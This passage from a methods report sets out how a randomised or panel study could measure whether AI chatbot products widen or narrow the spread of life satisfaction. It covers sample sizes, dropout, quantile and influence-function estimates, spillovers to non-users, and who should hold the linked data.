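But the table by baseline wellbeing shows that the company has more than two options. If it gave the new version only to users who start at 7 or higher, the average gain across all users would be 0.05 instead of 0.03, and on these figures no band would lose. It would have to ask users how satisfied they are with their lives and treat them differently based on their answers, which many might not accept. It could instead keep the old version as the default for everyone and try to find out what harmed the least satisfied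 users before releasing anything.

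## A study that could detect a change in the spread of wellbeing

The invented trial in the specimen assessment, Anthropic's survey, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment in giving up AI all covered only chatbot users. A study of the spread of wellbeing across a whole population has to sample that population, and would need many more participants than the wellbeing trials so far.

### Setting it up

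The researchers would draw adults at random from a register of addresses, and phone or visit those who aren't online. Cruces and colleagues recruited through three survey companies and required participants to use a computer. That was reasonable for a 20-minute test of office work, but a wellbeing study with the same rule would leave out people who have only a phone.

Participants would rate their life satisfaction twice, a few weeks apart, before learning which group they are in. The two ratings would show how much scores vary between surveys when nothing has changed. Researchers would also ask for permission to link usage records at this stage, so that participants' group assignment can't affect whether they agree.

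The next step is to randomise. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends sorting participants by characteristics measured beforehand and randomising within each category. If the categories are bands of life satisfaction, the two groups will start with almost the same spread, unlike the groups in the Israeli trial of Kai.

Anyone can already open a free chatbot, so the offer has to add something, such as a paid plan, setup help, or a product that isn't yet on sale. The offer shouldn't require people to use the product, because a population study should show a small effect if most people ignore the app. The students in the Flourish trial had to open the app at least twice a week, so the average of 3.49 days a week that Cachia and colleagues report doesn't show how often people would open it unprompted.

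A company that plans to release a product to everyone can release it to different groups in a random order. If four groups get it three months apart, the last group serves as a comparison for nine months. After that everyone has the product, so a staggered rollout can't measure slow effects, such as friendships that never form.

Usage records help separate adoption from users' gains. A company only has records for its own products, so the surveys must also ask about other AI products. People who refuse to share their records can stay in the study, because the main comparison only needs their group and their survey answers.

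The researchers would repeat the survey after, say, one, six, twelve and twenty-four months. Both groups should also answer the height question at the end, in case the product has changed how people use rating scales.

### People who stop answering

Dropout is a bigger problem for the spread than for the average. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and the least satisfied 1% of one group stop answering, that group's standard deviation falls by 0.06. That is as large as many of the effects a study would look for.

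As a simple precaution, the researchers can pay both groups the same. They can also pick a random subset of the people who dropped out and try much harder to reach them, with home visits and larger payments. If 3,000 people stop answering and the researchers reach everyone in a random sample of 600 of them, each of those 600 counts five times in the results.

Statistical weights are a cheaper way to correct for people leaving the study. *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020) develops weights for missing answers and discusses using them with measures of distribution. But weighting assumes that people who left resemble those with similar characteristics who stayed, and someone who left because of a breakdown may not resemble any of them. Filling the gaps with simulated answers from a language model would be worse, because they understate the spread.

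### Effects on the distribution

The simplest estimate is the difference between the two groups' standard deviations. It describes the distribution, and doesn't show which part of it moved.

Quantile treatment effects can show a change in the spread of wellbeing. Each one is the difference between two groups' scores at the same rank, such as a tenth of the way up each group. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, used these effects to study a welfare reform in Connecticut, which let recipients keep more of their earnings but limited benefits to 21 months. The state had randomly assigned about 4,800 women to the new rules or the old ones. Once the time limit began to take effect, average income was only $14 a quarter higher under the new rules. But there was no difference at the lowest 18 percentiles, income was up to $300 lower at the next 24, and it was up to $300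 higher in much of the upper half. In the working paper, Bitler and colleagues report that whether the new rules were judged better than the old ones depended partly on how much aversion to inequality was assumed.

Bitler and colleagues stress that these figures don't show the reform's effect on particular women, since the reform may have changed who was at each rank. A negative effect at some rank proves that some people lost, but doesn't identify them. The 2022 paper *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* gives a related result, which it calls standard. The average squared difference between the two distributions, rank by rank, cannot exceed the average squared effect on individuals. Quantile effects can therefore understate how much a product changes people's lives, but not overstate it.

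Comparing percentiles works poorly for life satisfaction because they rarely move, and the standard errors can also mislead. In a job training trial that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* reanalyses, about 30% of people earned nothing. The estimated effect at the 10th percentile was zero, with a standard error of zero. That standard error came from the many identical values and doesn't mean the effect was known with certainty. For answers on a 0 to 10 scale, it is safer to compare the share of people at or below each score.

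### Recentred influence functions

An influence function measures how much each person contributes to a statistic. *RIF Regression via Sensitivity Curves* (2021) describes a simple version that leaves one person out and recalculates the statistic. Without a product, our five people score 2, 5, 7, 8 and 8, and the standard deviation is 2.28. It falls to 1.22 if we leave out the person at 2, so that person widens the spread a great deal. It rises to 2.49 if we instead leave out the person at 7, who therefore narrows the spread slightly.

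For the standard deviation, the recentred version of the influence function is

contribution of a score x = s + [(x − m)² − s²]/(2s)

where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. The person at 2 contributes 4.65, the people at 5 and 7 contribute 1.36 each, and the two at 8 contribute 2.02 each. These figures average 2.28, the standard deviation itself. ("Recentred" refers to adding s at the front. Without it the average would be zero.)

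*Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) proposed using such contributions as the outcome in an ordinary regression, which can then relate the spread to several characteristics at once, such as age, income and AI use. *Recentered influence functions (RIFs) in Stata* (Rios-Avila, 2020) provides software that does this for the standard deviation, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index. The method is accurate only for small changes, and *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2018) advises always reporting the approximation error.

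Rios-Avila warns against treating the coefficient from a whole-population regression as the effect of universal use. Suppose a product raises every user's satisfaction by one point, a fifth of people use it, and users would otherwise be just like non-users, with a standard deviation of 2. Regressing each person's contribution to the standard deviation on AI use gives a coefficient of about 0.15. That coefficient describes a slight rise in adoption from one fifth, which widens the spread because a few more people pull ahead of the rest. If everyone used the product, everyone would gain a point and the spread would be the same as if no one did. In a trial, analysts can avoid the mistake by calculating contributions separately in each group. The difference between the two groups' average contributions is then the difference in their standard deviations.

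The same product shows why a study has to specify which comparison it makes. *Identification and Estimation of Distributional Impacts of Interventions* (Firpo, 2010) distinguishes the effect of giving a programme to everyone instead of no one, the effect among those who take part, and the effect of the programme at its current level of use. For this product, the first two effects on the standard deviation are zero, but current use has raised it from 2.00 to 2.04. A government worried about AI's effect so far needs the figure for current use, while one planning free access for all needs the comparison between everyone and no one.

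### Effects on people who started low

None of these estimates shows how the least satisfied people fared. To find out, analysts compare people in the two groups who gave the same answers before the trial. This gives an average for each band of starting answers, which can hide losses within the band. The tests by Kim and colleagues can add a lower limit on how many people gained.

Gains for people who started low don't guarantee a narrower spread. The link between individual effects and the distribution is

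variance with the product = variance without it + 2 × covariance of effect and score without it + variance of the effects

Suppose an app raises satisfaction by 0.1 points on average among people who started in the lower half and lowers it by 0.1 on average in the upper half. Let the variance without the app be 4 and the correlation between starting scores and later scores without the app be 0.6. Twice the covariance between the app's effect and satisfaction without the app is then −0.19. If effects also vary at random within each half, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the effects is 0.26. The variance of satisfaction rises to 4 − 0.19 + 0.26 = 4.07, so the spread widens slightly even though the less satisfied half gained on average and the other half lost. A study should report both the change in variance and the average effect in each half.

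### How a narrowing can appear from nothing

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. If the average is 7 and the correlation between two surveys is 0.6, the expected second score of someone who first answered x is

7 + 0.6 × (x − 7)

People who answered 3 will average 4.6 the next time, and people who answered 10 will average 8.8. A company that surveyed its users before and after a launch could therefore report that its least satisfied users gained 1.6 points and its most satisfied lost 1.2. But the product could have had no effect, and the standard deviation could be 2 in both surveys if other people moved to the extremes. Sorting people by their final score reverses the pattern, so those who end at 3 appear to have fallen, because they averaged 4.6 beforehand.

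The control group solves this because people who answered 3 drift upwards in both groups, so the product's effect is only the difference between the groups. Researchers without a control group can use the two surveys before the launch, sorting people by the first and measuring their starting level with the second. This removes much of the illusion, but not the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime.

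### How many people it would take

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation s in a group of n people is about s/√(2n). The difference between the standard deviations of two such groups has a standard error of about s/√n, or 2/√n if s is 2. A study has an 80% chance of finding an effect significant at the 5% level if the true effect is about 2.8 times its standard error.

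Suppose a product raises satisfaction by 0.1 for everyone who would be in the upper half without it, and lowers it by 0.1 for everyone who would be in the lower half. The average doesn't change, and the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.081. The number of people in each group must then be

n = (2.8 × 2/0.081)²

or about 4,800. That assumes everyone offered the product uses it. If only a fifth do, the rise is about a fifth as large, and the study needs about 25 times as many people.

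| Who gains and loses 0.1 points | Rise in standard deviation | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower halves by score without the product | 0.081 | 4,800 |
| Upper and lower halves by score before the trial | 0.050 | 12,700 |
| As in the first row, but only a fifth use the product | 0.016 | 120,000 |

The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.6 between scores before and after. With that correlation, a direct test of whether the two halves responded differently needs only about 4,000 people per group, because it uses the starting scores. Measuring wellbeing beforehand therefore reduces the sample needed by thousands of people, though the direct test doesn't measure the spread.

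These figures are somewhat too low for countries where most people report high wellbeing, because a long tail of very low scores makes the standard deviation harder to estimate precisely. A moderately long tail could increase the figures by half.

Most researchers couldn't run a study of 240,000 people, but a different design could need far fewer. In the last row, four fifths of each group ignore the offer and add only noise. Researchers could ask people beforehand whether they would try the product and randomise access only among those who say yes. If the answers were accurate, about 4,800 people per group would be enough, though researchers would also need an ordinary survey of everyone else to work out the spread across the population. People misjudge what they will use, so the study would need more people than that. The design also assumes that the product has no effect on people who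 don't use it.

### When the product affects people without it

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work and there are 200 jobs. A study gives a random half of them an AI tool that writes better applications. If nobody had the tool, 20% of each half would find work. Instead, 25% of the people with the tool find work, and 15% of the others do.

The trial shows a gain of 10 percentage points, but the town has no more jobs than before. If everyone had the tool, 20% would find work, the same share as if nobody had it. The trial also gives the wrong estimate of the effect on spread. If a job is worth 2 points of life satisfaction and scores otherwise have a variance of 4, the standard deviation is about 0.06 higher among people with the tool than among people without it, but giving it to everyone would not change the spread.

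Randomising whole towns would solve this problem. Some towns would get no tool, some would get it for half their jobseekers, and others would get it for all. Comparing the jobseekers left out in the half-covered towns (15%) with those in towns without the tool (20%) would show the harm to people left out, which a trial that randomises individuals would miss.

People in the same town resemble each other, so each additional person there adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

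1 + (M − 1)ρ

where M is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the correlation between people in the same town. For the standard deviation, ρ applies to their contributions to the spread, not to their scores. If ρ is 0.01 and researchers survey 500 people per town, the factor is 6, and the 4,800 people per group become about 29,000 in 58 towns. With 100 people per town the factor is 2, so 9,600 people in 96 towns would do. More towns with fewer people in each is the better choice if the researchers can arrange it. But if only a fifth of people use the tool, even this design needs about 240,000 people and 2,400 towns per group.

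Randomising firms has a similar drawback, and researchers also have to keep surveying workers after they are laid off. No choice of towns or firms captures every spillover. For example, when a company replaces a call centre in another country with a chatbot, the people it lays off are not in the study.

### Panels that already exist

Building on an existing panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would save years of recruitment. *A symposium on Understanding Society* (2023) explains that cross-sectional surveys, even repeated ones, make it hard to tell lasting differences between people from changes in their lives.

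Understanding Society, the UK's main household panel, seems the best candidate. It began in 2009 with around 40,000 households, according to Verian's *Innovation Panel technical report* (2023), and it asks about life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. It has a separate Innovation Panel for testing survey methods. *Innovation Panel wave 16* (2024) describes experiments with people interviewed online, in person and by phone, so a pilot there could include people who are rarely online. Researchers can get the data through the UK Data Service, according to Understanding Society's *Innovation Panel, Waves 1-17, User Guide* (2025).

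In the US, the Census Bureau survey that Bather and colleagues analysed covers both AI use at work and life satisfaction. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI in February 2026 for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Because the survey is a panel, Pew could match those responses with the same people's answers to wellbeing questions in another wave. The German panel that Giuntella and colleagues used has workers' own reports of their exposure to AI and life satisfaction scores going back long before chatbots.

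Other surveys have suitable questions but weaker samples. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used an internet survey in all 50 states that asked about both AI use and depressive symptoms, but its participants were not a random sample. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6* is part of a series that follows people over time and has questions for both users and non-users of AI. It recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and its participants are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

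A paper for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that countries develop household survey questions on whether people use AI, how often, in which area of life and for which activities, and whether they are aware of it. It also advises testing how respondents understand the questions, which is wise when many people use AI features without knowing it. For a study of the spread of wellbeing, a panel would also need:

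- life satisfaction from 0 to 10, with the same wording in every wave
- which AI products people use, and whether they pay for them
- why non-users don't use AI
- whether AI has affected people who don't use it, for example through a lost job or a work schedule set by software
- permission to link usage records and official records.

Survey questions about effects on non-users are the hardest to write, because someone who didn't get a job rarely knows whether another applicant used a chatbot. Tax and benefit records can help. They usually cover many people and measure income precisely, and they continue after someone stops answering surveys.

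A panel without random offers can still compare users with similar non-users. Firpo's method gives more weight to non-users who resemble users. If three quarters of people with certain characteristics use AI, each non-user with those characteristics counts four times in an estimate of what the whole population would look like without AI. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both AI use and wellbeing, which is hard to believe when loneliness leads people to chatbots. It also assumes that AI doesn't affect non-users. Offering AI access to randomly chosen panel members would be far more convincing, and the panel's earlier waves would provide their starting scores.

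### Who should hold the data

This linked data would reveal who is miserable, who has lost a job, and who talks to a chatbot late at night. The company that makes the chatbot shouldn't hold the data. It has a commercial interest in the results, it could use the answers to target unhappy customers, and people might answer less honestly if they knew the company would see their answers.

A national statistics office or a data archive would be a better place to hold the data. The company would send it each participant's weekly minutes of use and broad types of activity, under a study number, but no conversations. The survey organisation would send the answers under the same number and keep the names and addresses it needs for follow-up. Analysts would publish their planned analysis first, then work inside the archive's secure system and take out only summary results. The company could check its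 usage figures for errors but could not block publication.

Participants should consent to each kind of data collection separately, so that someone can agree to the surveys but refuse to share usage or tax records. They should be able to withdraw a permission later without leaving the study.

Archives usually withhold figures for very small groups, which could hide the people at the bottom of the scale. The archive should instead combine the lowest scores into one band, such as 0 to 2, and publish the standard deviation and the other measures of spread calculated from everyone's exact answers.
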